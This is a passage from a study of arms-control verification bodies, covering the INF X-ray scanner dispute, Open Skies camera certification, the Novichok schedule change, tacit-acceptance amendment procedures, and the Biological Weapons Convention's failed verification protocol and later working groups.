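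The most troublesome piece of equipment was CargoScan, an American X-ray machine for railcars leaving the missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The factory had made SS-20s and was making SS-25s, and inspectors could tell them apart by using CargoScan to measure a missile's second stage inside its canister. The protocol gave the United States a right to install imaging equipment and use it on missiles leaving the plant, but in June 1989 Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures, according to the agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

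The memorandum allowed the Americans to image only the second stage, which was 307 centimetres long, with margins of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. The Soviet side could shield the rest of the missile. If the image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it and scan again.

The memorandum also covered some disagreements and breakdowns. If the parties could not choose between two kinds of sensor for checking where the X-rays went, they could use both. If the scanner failed and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave, unless the Soviet side had caused the fault. But the memorandum did not specify who would decide when the newly installed scanner was ready for use.

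American experts installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested the system and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile reached the gate, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building under American observation while their governments discussed what to do.

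On the evening of 9 March, the plant's officials announced that the railcar would leave. The American commander protested and asked them to open the canister, and they did. The protocol allowed the Americans to look inside eight canisters a year. Later that day, two more missiles left after manual checks but no scan.

US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. The Defense Secretary's representative to the commission led the American team. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, the two sides agreed after five days on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the scanner was working by the end of March, 22 months after the treaty entered into force.

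Part of the delay was technical. The Los Angeles Times (June 1989) reported that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" and that complex instruments had caused delays. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, a later account of the crisis, also gives the scanner's complexity as one reason it was behind schedule. The changes that satisfied the Soviet side did not reduce what the scanner could do under the memorandum, so a joint readiness test before the first railcar arrived might have prevented the crisis.

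The commission was much less successful when the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty's central ban by developing a prohibited missile, which Russia denied. The commission met in November 2016 for the first time since 2003 (Tabirian, 2016, *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*). That meeting made no progress on the dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A second meeting followed in December 2017, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

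### Open Skies and the move to digital cameras

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, allows its parties to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. An aircraft may carry four categories of sensor: optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and a type of imaging radar. The treaty text, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), permits a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres for optical and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar.

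Testers work out the lowest height at which a camera stays within its limit, so an aircraft with a sharper camera has to fly higher. Such a limit can remain useful when the technology changes, because it applies to digital cameras as easily as to film cameras.

The treaty introduced the sensors in stages. Until the end of 2005, an aircraft needed only optical cameras, and infrared sensors required the observed state's agreement. After that, the parties could use the full set of sensors, although most flights relied on optical cameras.

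The Open Skies Consultative Commission, where every party has a seat, can also admit new categories of sensor or approve improvements to existing ones. Under Article X, such decisions are not amendments, so they need no ratification. The test-ban treaty's bodies would not be able to add a new technology this way. But the Open Skies commission decides by consensus, and the treaty had 34 parties, any of which could block a proposal. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, informal working groups prepare the technical decisions, including those on sensors and aircraft certification.

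The Open Skies parties first discussed digital sensors in the commission's documents in 2007, according to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*. Film was becoming expensive and hard to maintain, and at a 2010 review conference the parties accepted that they would soon need to replace it. The commission then had to agree on how to test digital cameras and how to process and copy their images, because an observing state must give the observed state a copy.

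A state that wants approval for a digital camera first sends technical data on the aircraft and sensor to all the other parties. It then demonstrates the equipment, including how it processes and duplicates images, and lets other states' experts examine it. Any party can request a meeting of the working group on certification to ask questions.

In February 2016 Russia began this process for a digital camera on its Tu-154 aircraft. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques would give Russia a significant advantage in studying American bases, ports and other infrastructure. A Brookings article that argued for staying in the treaty reported that State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials said the camera was within the treaty's limits and added no new capabilities. The parties approved the camera for two Russian aircraft later that year, nine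 years after the first discussions.

Russia then put the camera on a newer aircraft, the Tu-214. In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 states examined it at an airfield near Moscow, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Every delegation except the American one signed the certification document on 11 September. Certification required unanimity, so the US refusal blocked it.

The United States gave no reason at the time, but a State Department official later told the Senate that the department had needed to consult more technical experts. Reif (2018) reported in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* that the United States told the other parties on 19 September that it would certify the aircraft, and formally did so five days later.

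Sergei Ryzhkov, the chief of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, had a different explanation. He said the Americans could not accept that Russia was five to seven years ahead of them in digital equipment (The Moscow Times, 2018). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the United States was behind. It had planned to have digital cameras fully in service by late 2019, but in April 2020 an American aircraft with the new cameras was still in testing and needed recertification (Trevithick, 2020, *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet*). In a body that decides by consensus, the first state to modernise needs the agreement of states that may benefit from delay.

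National legislatures can add another obstacle. A US law of August 2018 withheld money to implement commission decisions to certify infrared or radar sensors unless Russia met conditions on compliance. The treaty already listed both kinds of sensor, and the main US complaint about Russian compliance concerned limits on flights over Kaliningrad, not sensor performance.

The two-week refusal of the Tu-214 had little practical effect, because the parties made no ordinary treaty flights in 2018. Georgia had refused to support any distribution of flights that included a Russian flight over its territory, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre. Under Article III, if the parties cannot agree within three weeks on the flights involving a particular state, that state's previous distribution continues. The parties did not act on this rule, and flights stopped for everyone until they agreed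 on a distribution for 2019.

### The chemical weapons equipment list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, separates scientific advice from the approval of equipment. The Director-General of the treaty's organisation appoints 25 independent experts to its Scientific Advisory Board after consulting the parties. The board gives non-binding advice on developments in science and technology and can set up temporary working groups.

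Advice from such a board can take years to affect verification. In the 2000s a working group of the board examined how laboratories could find traces of chemical weapons in blood and urine. The organisation ran its first practice exercise for this work in 2010 and designated the first laboratories to do it in 2016, without any party having to ratify the change.

Inspectors can carry only equipment on a list that the organisation's Technical Secretariat prepares and the Conference of the States Parties approves. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority, as under the test-ban treaty. It approved the first list in May 1997, within a month of the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force, because a preparatory commission had spent four years on the technical work.

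Once an item is on the list, the Secretariat calibrates and approves each unit and attaches documents or devices to prove its identity. The inspected state can examine the equipment at the border and exclude any item that does not match the approved description or lacks proof of approval. It has no general right to reject a listed instrument, such as a chemical analyser, because of what it can do. Under the INF memorandum, by contrast, an escort who doubted that an item was suitable could keep it out.

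### Changes that leave rights alone

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, let joint commissions change the protocols to their treaties on long-range nuclear weapons without ratification, if both parties agreed and the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". START, signed in 1991, gave this power to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, gave it to the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

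New START allowed inspectors to use neutron detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission could have approved a newer detector that did the same job, because it would not have changed either side's rights. Letting inspectors take X-ray images of warheads would have required an amendment and ratification, because it would have given them a new right. A more sensitive detector that also revealed something about a warhead's design would have been harder to place in either category. The treaty named no outside judge, so the commission could act only if both sides agreed that a change was minor.

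The INF Treaty's test of "viability and effectiveness" allowed broader changes than START's formula. In the 1989 memorandum, the parties agreed to open large vehicles leaving the two monitored plants instead of weighing them. They also lowered the minimum length at which Soviet inspectors could examine cargo leaving the American plant, from 3.68 metres to 3.25. Under START's formula, a party could have argued that the second change affected substantive obligations, because it brought more cargo under inspection.

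Neither commission could work once one side stopped attending. Russia postponed a New START commission meeting due in Cairo in November 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The commission did not meet again before the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Where one party can stall

| Body | Decision rule | What it could adopt without ratification | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
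| Group of Scientific Experts | Consensus | Nothing binding | 20 years, including three trials |
| INF Special Verification Commission | Both parties | Equipment, procedures and other improvements | 22 months to get the scanner working |
| Open Skies Consultative Commission | Consensus | New sensor categories and better sensors | Nine years from first discussing digital sensors to approving Russia's camera |
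| Chemical weapons Conference | Consensus, then two-thirds | The list of inspection equipment | Under a month for the first list, after four years' preparation |
| START and New START commissions | Both parties | Protocol changes that leave substantive rights alone | No fixed period |

A veto did less damage where the treaty had already granted a right to the equipment. At Votkinsk the United States could point to its right to scan missiles, so the Soviet refusal quickly became a dispute between foreign ministers. In the Open Skies case, the parties had approved the same camera two years earlier, which made the American refusal hard to defend. A state that blocks a new category of sensor is much safer, because it has not promised to accept one and does not have to explain why it prefers the existing equipment.

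The stage at which states can veto equipment also matters. Under Open Skies, a state could block a type of sensor, then block an aircraft carrying an approved one. Under the chemical weapons treaty, states make one political decision, on the equipment list, and the Secretariat checks each unit. This removes many opportunities for delay but requires states to trust an international staff with the equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept this arrangement at their missile plants, where the host worried that a device might reveal more than the treaty allowed.

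## Changing verification rules without ratifying an amendment

Most of the commissions described so far could change equipment or procedures only if every member agreed. Some treaties with more than a hundred parties instead let a majority change technical rules, and the new rules bind states that never ratified them.

### Why ordinary amendments are slow

Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none was accepted by the required two-thirds of the parties, according to *Conventions*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. In 1974 governments put all six sets of amendments into a new convention, which entered into force in May 1980. A safety rule adopted in 1966 therefore took about 14 years to become binding.

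These amendments could fail without opposition, because a government that did nothing had the same effect as one that refused, and most governments had more urgent business.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is even harder to amend through the ordinary procedure. *Article XV*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out a procedure much like the test-ban treaty's. One vote against defeats an amendment, and every state that voted yes must ratify it before it takes effect for any state.

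Here too, a government unsure whether its parliament would ratify an amendment can avoid blocking it by abstaining. But when the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Convention, it required the US representative to vote yes or no on every amendment, and the President to submit any adopted amendment to the Senate. If the United States votes no, the amendment fails. If it votes yes, the amendment cannot take effect until the United States ratifies it. The Senate can therefore block any amendment for all 193 parties.

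### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The 1974 version of SOLAS began counting a government's silence on an amendment as acceptance rather than non-acceptance. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object before then. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces Article VIII, which sets out the steps.

Any party can propose an amendment. The International Maritime Organization circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee meets to consider it, and every party can take part in that consideration. Adoption needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a different period of at least one year if the committee chooses one. It fails if more than a third of the parties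 object, or if the objectors' combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A few states with very large fleets could therefore block a change that most governments wanted.

An amendment takes effect six months after it is accepted. In November 2022, for example, the committee set 1 January 2024 as the acceptance date for one group of changes, according to a UK government treaty paper (2026). Under the six-month rule, those changes took effect on 1 July 2024, about 20 months after adoption. IMO says this usually takes 18 to 24 months.

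A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but the objection may hurt its shipowners. Ships carry certificates showing that they meet the convention's standards, and ports in other countries normally accept them. Once an amendment is in force, the other parties need not recognise an objector's certificates on the matters it covers. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, during which the others must still recognise its certificates.

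In May 2006 the committee used tacit acceptance to add a new kind of monitoring, requiring passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages to report their identity and position by satellite. The rule took effect on 1 January 2008. But tacit acceptance does not apply to the convention's articles or to Chapter I of its annex, which contains the basic rules on surveying ships and inspecting them in port. Amendments to those need the express acceptance of two-thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them.

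### The Novichok change

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a fast procedure for changing its annexes. One annex lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. The Convention prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The schedules identify the chemicals that parties must declare and that inspectors check, so adding a chemical extends verification to it.

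Novichok agents are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations for fear of exposing intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison, and she died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

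Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The dates come mainly from *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty.

| Date | Step | Limit under Article XV(5) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The three states submit the proposal | None |
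| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends it | 90 days from receipt |
| April 2019 | Russia objects | 90 days from receiving the recommendation |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference of the States Parties adopts it | The Conference's next session |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | None |
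| 7 June 2020 | The change binds every party | 180 days from notification, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets another period |

If nobody had objected, the proposal would have passed automatically in mid-April 2019 and taken effect that October. Russia's objection sent the decision to the Conference, which delayed the change by about eight months. The objection could not defeat the proposal, because two-thirds of the Conference could outvote Russia.

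Russia had made its own five-part proposal in November 2018. The first two parts covered a small subset of the chemicals in the joint proposal. The other three added a further Novichok agent, two families of poisons called carbamates that the United States had once studied as weapons, and a disputed group of chemicals. The Council did not recommend the package, mainly because members disagreed about the last group. After a party objected to that outcome, the proposal also went to the Conference, as OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records.

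On 30 April 2019 Russia suggested merging the two proposals, but the three Western sponsors refused. The treaty's Technical Secretariat had found that the disputed group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia dropped that group in September. The Conference then adopted both proposals together by consensus in a few seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The possibility of a vote probably helped, because Russia had more to gain from getting part of its own list adopted than from losing a vote on the other proposal.

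The process took 600 days. A state could have used that time to dismantle facilities it wanted to hide, since parties did not have to declare any that they had dismantled before the change took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia had announced in April 2018, before the joint proposal, that it would demolish the Shikhany centre, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok agents originated. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules.

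The Convention also sets no deadline for declaring a facility that already works with a chemical when that chemical is added to the schedule. The Secretariat set a deadline of 2 October 2020 for such facilities in OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Parties did not have to report their 2020 activities with the new chemicals until 31 March 2021. Before that date, inspectors who found such activities could record them only for future monitoring, "without legal implications at this stage". The change therefore bound all parties from June 2020, but inspectors could not fully enforce it for almost ten months.

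### How far the chemical weapons route extends

The Novichok decision was the first change to the schedules, although Costanzi and Koblentz call it the first modification of the treaty. The parties had already used the simplified procedure in 1999 to change the Verification Annex, which contains the rules for declarations and inspections. That change showed that the procedure can loosen verification as well as tighten it. The 1999 change concerned saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that laboratories need in tiny amounts for medical tests. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI*, transfers of five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes no longer required the normal period of advance notice.

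The parties can make any change to the schedules this way, but changes to the other annexes must be "of an administrative or technical nature". The procedure cannot be used to change parts of the annex on confidentiality or most of the rules on challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice inspection of another. The drafters prevented a majority vote from changing the rules for the most intrusive checks, as the test-ban treaty's drafters did for on-site inspections.

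Article XV does not settle whether a new kind of monitoring, such as permanent sensors inside chemical plants, would count as a technical change. A party that saw it as a new obligation could object, but the Conference would then decide both the classification and the proposal, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. By contrast, Article IV(23) of the test-ban treaty expressly requires a full amendment to add a new monitoring technology, so a majority of its parties could not add satellite monitoring by classifying it as a technical change.

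### Adjustments to the ozone rules

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gives a majority more explicit power to bind a minority, but over a narrower subject. Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" production and consumption limits for substances the treaty already controls. They must base the decision on periodic scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments, and the secretariat must circulate proposals six months before the meeting.

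The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other parties voting. If 90 of 100 voting developing countries and 15 of 40 other voting parties are in favour, the adjustment has 75 per cent of the votes but fails because most of the second group did not support it. The original 1987 rule required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users great influence. The parties replaced that rule in the London Amendment of 1990, which is available on the UN Environment Programme's website.

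An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. A state that cannot accept it can opt out only by leaving the treaty. Adjustments adopted in London on 29 June 1990 took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of those adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 also took effect after about eight months, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

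Between 1990 and 2018 the parties adopted adjustments by consensus at seven meetings, so nobody knows how a large state would react to being outvoted. The possibility of a vote may still have made holdouts more willing to compromise.

Adjustments cannot add a substance to the treaty, so the parties had to use a full amendment to bring hydrofluorocarbons under control in 2016. Adjustments also cannot create new checks. In September 1997 the parties used both procedures at one meeting. They adopted an adjustment that brought forward the phase-out date for methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries. They also adopted an amendment that required each party to license imports and exports of controlled substances, which helps governments detect smuggling. The licensing rule took effect only in November 1999, and only for states that had ratified it.

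### The routes compared

| Route | Votes needed | Time to effect | Can one party block it? | Does it cover a wholly new kind of monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment of the Chemical Weapons Convention | A majority of all parties with none against, then ratification by every state that voted yes | No limit | Yes | Yes |
| Change to the Convention's annexes | A Council recommendation and no objection within 90 days; otherwise the Conference, by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus | About a year if nobody objects; 20 months for Novichok agents | No, but it can cause delay | Only if the change is "administrative or technical" |
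| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, including majorities of developing and other parties | About eight months in 1990–91 and 1995–96 | No | No |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of those voting, then no objection from over a third of parties or from half of world tonnage | Usually 18 to 24 months | No, but it can exempt itself | Yes, as with satellite tracking of ships |

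### Rules that no legislature approved

A legislature can read a treaty before ratifying it. If a meeting of officials later changes the rules by majority vote, or without any party objecting, the country's citizens may be subject to inspections that the legislature never voted for. The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a related problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

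The case was about methyl bromide, which developed countries had to stop producing and consuming by 2005, except for amounts that the parties "decide to permit" for critical uses. In November 2003 the parties deadlocked over these exemptions and called a special meeting for March 2004. There they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also said governments should take available stocks into account and minimise each use.

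The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency should have reduced new production to reflect existing stocks, which may have been large enough to cover the whole year's critical uses. The US Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only to the extent that they were consistent with the Protocol, and NRDC believed this made the parties' decisions part of American law.

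The court disagreed, so it did not decide whether the agency had followed the decisions. If the decisions were law, the judges reasoned, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. To avoid that constitutional problem, they read the Protocol as creating an "ongoing international political commitment". They gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, the judges argued, nobody would think American law had changed.

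A decision to approve a new verification tool could raise the same problem. The other parties might expect the United States to install the tool at private plants, but an American court might refuse to make a company comply unless Congress had required it by law.

In Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a lawyer from the US delegation to the 2003 and 2004 meetings thought the decisions could bind the United States internationally even if its courts could not enforce them. The lawyer criticised the court for treating them as only political, and had never heard anyone suggest that they entirely lacked legal force. The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change supports the lawyer's view in principle, since it accepted that a treaty can make later conference decisions binding.

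The judges also did not decide whether an adjustment under Article 2(9) could become enforceable in American courts without a new vote in Congress. Congress had defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", but both sides agreed that the decisions in this case were not adjustments. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the case left open whether American courts must follow the judgments of an international tribunal that the United States has agreed to obey.

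### Keeping legislatures in control

One answer to the consent objection is to delegate only a narrow power. A parliament that ratifies the Montreal Protocol approves Article 2(9), which lets a majority tighten the limits on listed substances but not add new ones. The D.C. Circuit objected partly because the Protocol contained no details about the critical-use exemption, so the later decisions filled gaps instead of interpreting the text. A treaty that specified what test a new monitor must pass and where parties must install it would leave a much smaller gap.

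The phrase "administrative or technical" gives a legislature less protection. The parties called the joint Novichok proposal a "technical change", although it brought two large families of chemicals under inspection. The Senate's requirement that amendments be submitted to it covers only those from an Amendment Conference, so it did not apply. But the Senate had also required the President to certify each year that the Schedule 1 limits were not significantly harming legitimate American business. In August 2019, before the Conference of the States Parties voted, the US Commerce Department asked for public comments on how the proposed additions would affect companies.

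Opt-outs protect national consent more directly. They work in shipping because ships need to enter foreign ports, so other states can put a state that opts out at a disadvantage. In arms control, the state most likely to refuse a new monitor may be the one the others most want to check. Excluding that state from a shared benefit, such as trade in a controlled material, would give it a reason to accept, but many arms control treaties provide no such benefit.

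A legislature can also accept future changes in advance. Kiribati's 2006 chemical weapons law (available on PacLII, a database of Pacific island law) defines the Chemical Weapons Convention to include annex amendments that "are, or will become, binding" on the country. This definition gives Kiribati a better legal basis for applying a change without returning to parliament, though officials may still need new regulations.

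Other states amend their own rules each time the treaty changes. Finland timed its new legislation on saxitoxin to begin on 31 October 1999, the day the treaty change took effect, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). Germany used a government regulation, which the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 255/03* (2003) describes as simplifying an existing duty at no extra cost to business. Canada was one of the three states that proposed the Novichok change, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change entered into force for Canada, eight months after it bound every party under Article XV.

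Legislatures can later limit their advance consent. After the 1997 adjustment on methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow a phase-out schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later brought the deadline forward, the adjustment would have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA would have needed a new law to enforce the earlier date.

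## Review conferences and what they have added to verification

The simplified procedures for changing technical rules start only when a party makes a proposal. A review conference, a periodic meeting at which the parties examine how a treaty is working, gives them a scheduled time to discuss those rules even if nobody has a proposal ready. Review conferences are commonly held every five years, though some draft AI treaties provide for a review every three years.

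The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no inspectors or routine checks. Its parties have tried for decades to add them through review conferences, and have had little else to rely on.

### What a review conference can do

Delegates usually meet for three or four weeks. They discuss the treaty article by article, then negotiate a final document that assesses the past five years and sets out plans for the next five. They adopt it by consensus, so a single objection can block it.

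Review conferences for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty decide matters of substance by consensus, partly out of habit. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote if delegates still disagree after a 48-hour delay, but delegates have never held one. The final document does not amend the treaty, so a majority would gain little by outvoting the states whose cooperation it needs.

A review conference's final document can still record how the parties interpret the treaty. For example, Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention the use of biological weapons, but the parties agreed at the 1996 review conference that the treaty prohibits it. Such an agreement can carry legal weight, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025. But a conference needs some wording to interpret, and the Convention has no provision on inspections that it could read broadly.

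### Three clauses on new science

Three arms control treaties tell their review conferences to consider new science or technology in almost the same words.

| Treaty | What a review "shall take into account" | When reviews take place |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed Treaty (1971), Article VII | "any relevant technological developments" | Once, after five years; then only if a majority of those attending want another |
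| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article XII | "any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to the treaty | Once, after five years; later reviews depend on the parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VIII(22) | "any relevant scientific and technological developments" | After five and ten years, then every five years unless the parties decide otherwise |

All three clauses impose an obligation of conduct, which the parties could meet by reading a background paper on new sensors at a conference and doing nothing more. None of the clauses mentions verification or requires a decision, and the test-ban treaty's ten-year review has the same weakness.

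Review conferences can stop when a treaty makes further ones optional, as happened with the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. Its parties held reviews in 1977, 1983 and 1989 and have held none since, although underwater drones have changed what a state could hide on the seabed and what others could find there.

The review clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a review the most power, because the review is a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, which already approves inspection equipment and can overrule an objecting party by vote. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system for a review to improve, so the parties would first have to agree to create one.

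### VEREX and its 21 measures

In September 1991 the third review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible checks "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. VEREX's *Report* (1993) describes its work.

The experts started with 21 measures that delegations had suggested. Some could work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, comparing declarations, or watching sites from satellites and aircraft. Others required access to a site. These included interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring by instruments or staff.

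They judged each measure on six criteria, including the quality of the information, the cost, the effect on legitimate research and the risk to commercial secrets. Another was whether the measure could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work, which is particularly hard in biology. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can grow microbes in the same kind of tank, and a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a treatment for it.

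VEREX found that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying. It then examined five combinations of measures, one of which joined declarations, information sharing, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. For example, a satellite might photograph a new building with heavy ventilation equipment. The photograph alone proves little, but if the owner has not declared the building, inspectors have a reason to visit and something specific to ask about. The experts agreed that some combinations could do more than the sum of their parts, though others could add to the measures' limitations.

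The report also dealt with two practical obstacles. Many measures needed an agreed list of dangerous agents, which the experts thought would be difficult to compile, and companies feared that inspectors would learn their secrets. The Netherlands and Canada had carried out a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. No host in these trials was trying to conceal a weapon, so they were better evidence about whether inspections could protect commercial secrets than about whether they could detect violations.

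VEREX concluded that some measures would help strengthen the Convention. Its report did not recommend a verification system, because the 1991 mandate did not ask for one. The experts adopted the report by consensus, but a majority of the parties could then require a conference to consider it, so no single state could block the conference. It met in September 1994.

### The protocol that failed

*Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (BWC Special Conference, 1994) noted that the Special Conference was delegates' first opportunity to bring political considerations into the discussion of the VEREX report. Delegates set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties and with no fixed deadline, to draft proposals for strengthening the treaty. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, covered "possible verification measures" that the parties might include, "as appropriate,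 in a legally binding instrument".

Progress was slow. A March 1997 draft in a report by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to submit a declaration within "[60] days" after the "[verification] protocol" entered into force. The brackets mark wording that delegates had still not agreed on after two years of talks, including the word "verification".

In spring 2001 Tóth, who also chaired this group, proposed a compromise text of about 210 pages. It provided for compulsory declarations of the most relevant facilities, short visits to a random selection of them, investigations of suspected breaches and a new organisation to run the system. On 25 July the United States rejected the text, saying further drafting could not fix it. The US delegation argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk.

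The fifth review conference met in November 2001. On its last day the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and delegates suspended the conference for a year to avoid an open collapse. When they returned in November 2002, they settled for annual meetings on subjects such as laboratory security and national laws, but not verification.

The other parties could legally have concluded a protocol among themselves after the US refused. But several governments had their own objections, particularly over export controls, and few wanted to open their laboratories and companies to visits when the country with the largest biotechnology industry would not.

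### Another working group

The ninth review conference, in December 2022, put verification back on the agenda by setting up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and international cooperation. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, notes that this group also works by consensus.

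The conference had encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 (CBW Events, 2025). The group did not adopt a final report that December and continued into 2026 (Guthrie, 2025), with no consequence for missing the date other than more meetings.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft text, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates how close they were to agreement, because each paragraph was agreed only provisionally. If the group failed to adopt the whole report, no state would be held to the parts it had accepted. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

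The hardest dispute was about trade. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes these transfer controls as deeply contested. Since the draft covers all seven topics, a state can hold up the verification text over a disagreement about export licences.

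Delegates made some progress on verification. According to a United Nations transcript, they agreed on 21 August that a further working group should discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. VEREX received nearly the same list in 1991. If the parties adopt the draft, the main verification result of four years of talks will be a mandate for further talks, although the draft would also create a standing mechanism for scientific advice.

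The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a message to delegates that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The group's report is meant for the tenth review conference in 2027. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had warned in August that if the 2027 conference only started a new process, the parties might have to wait until the 2032 review, 40 years after VEREX first met, to put the results into practice.

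### What the reviews did achieve

The most useful addition came in 1986, when the parties agreed at the second review conference to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the reports to cover vaccine factories, biodefence research and past weapons programmes. The reports are a political commitment, not a treaty duty, and no international body checks them.

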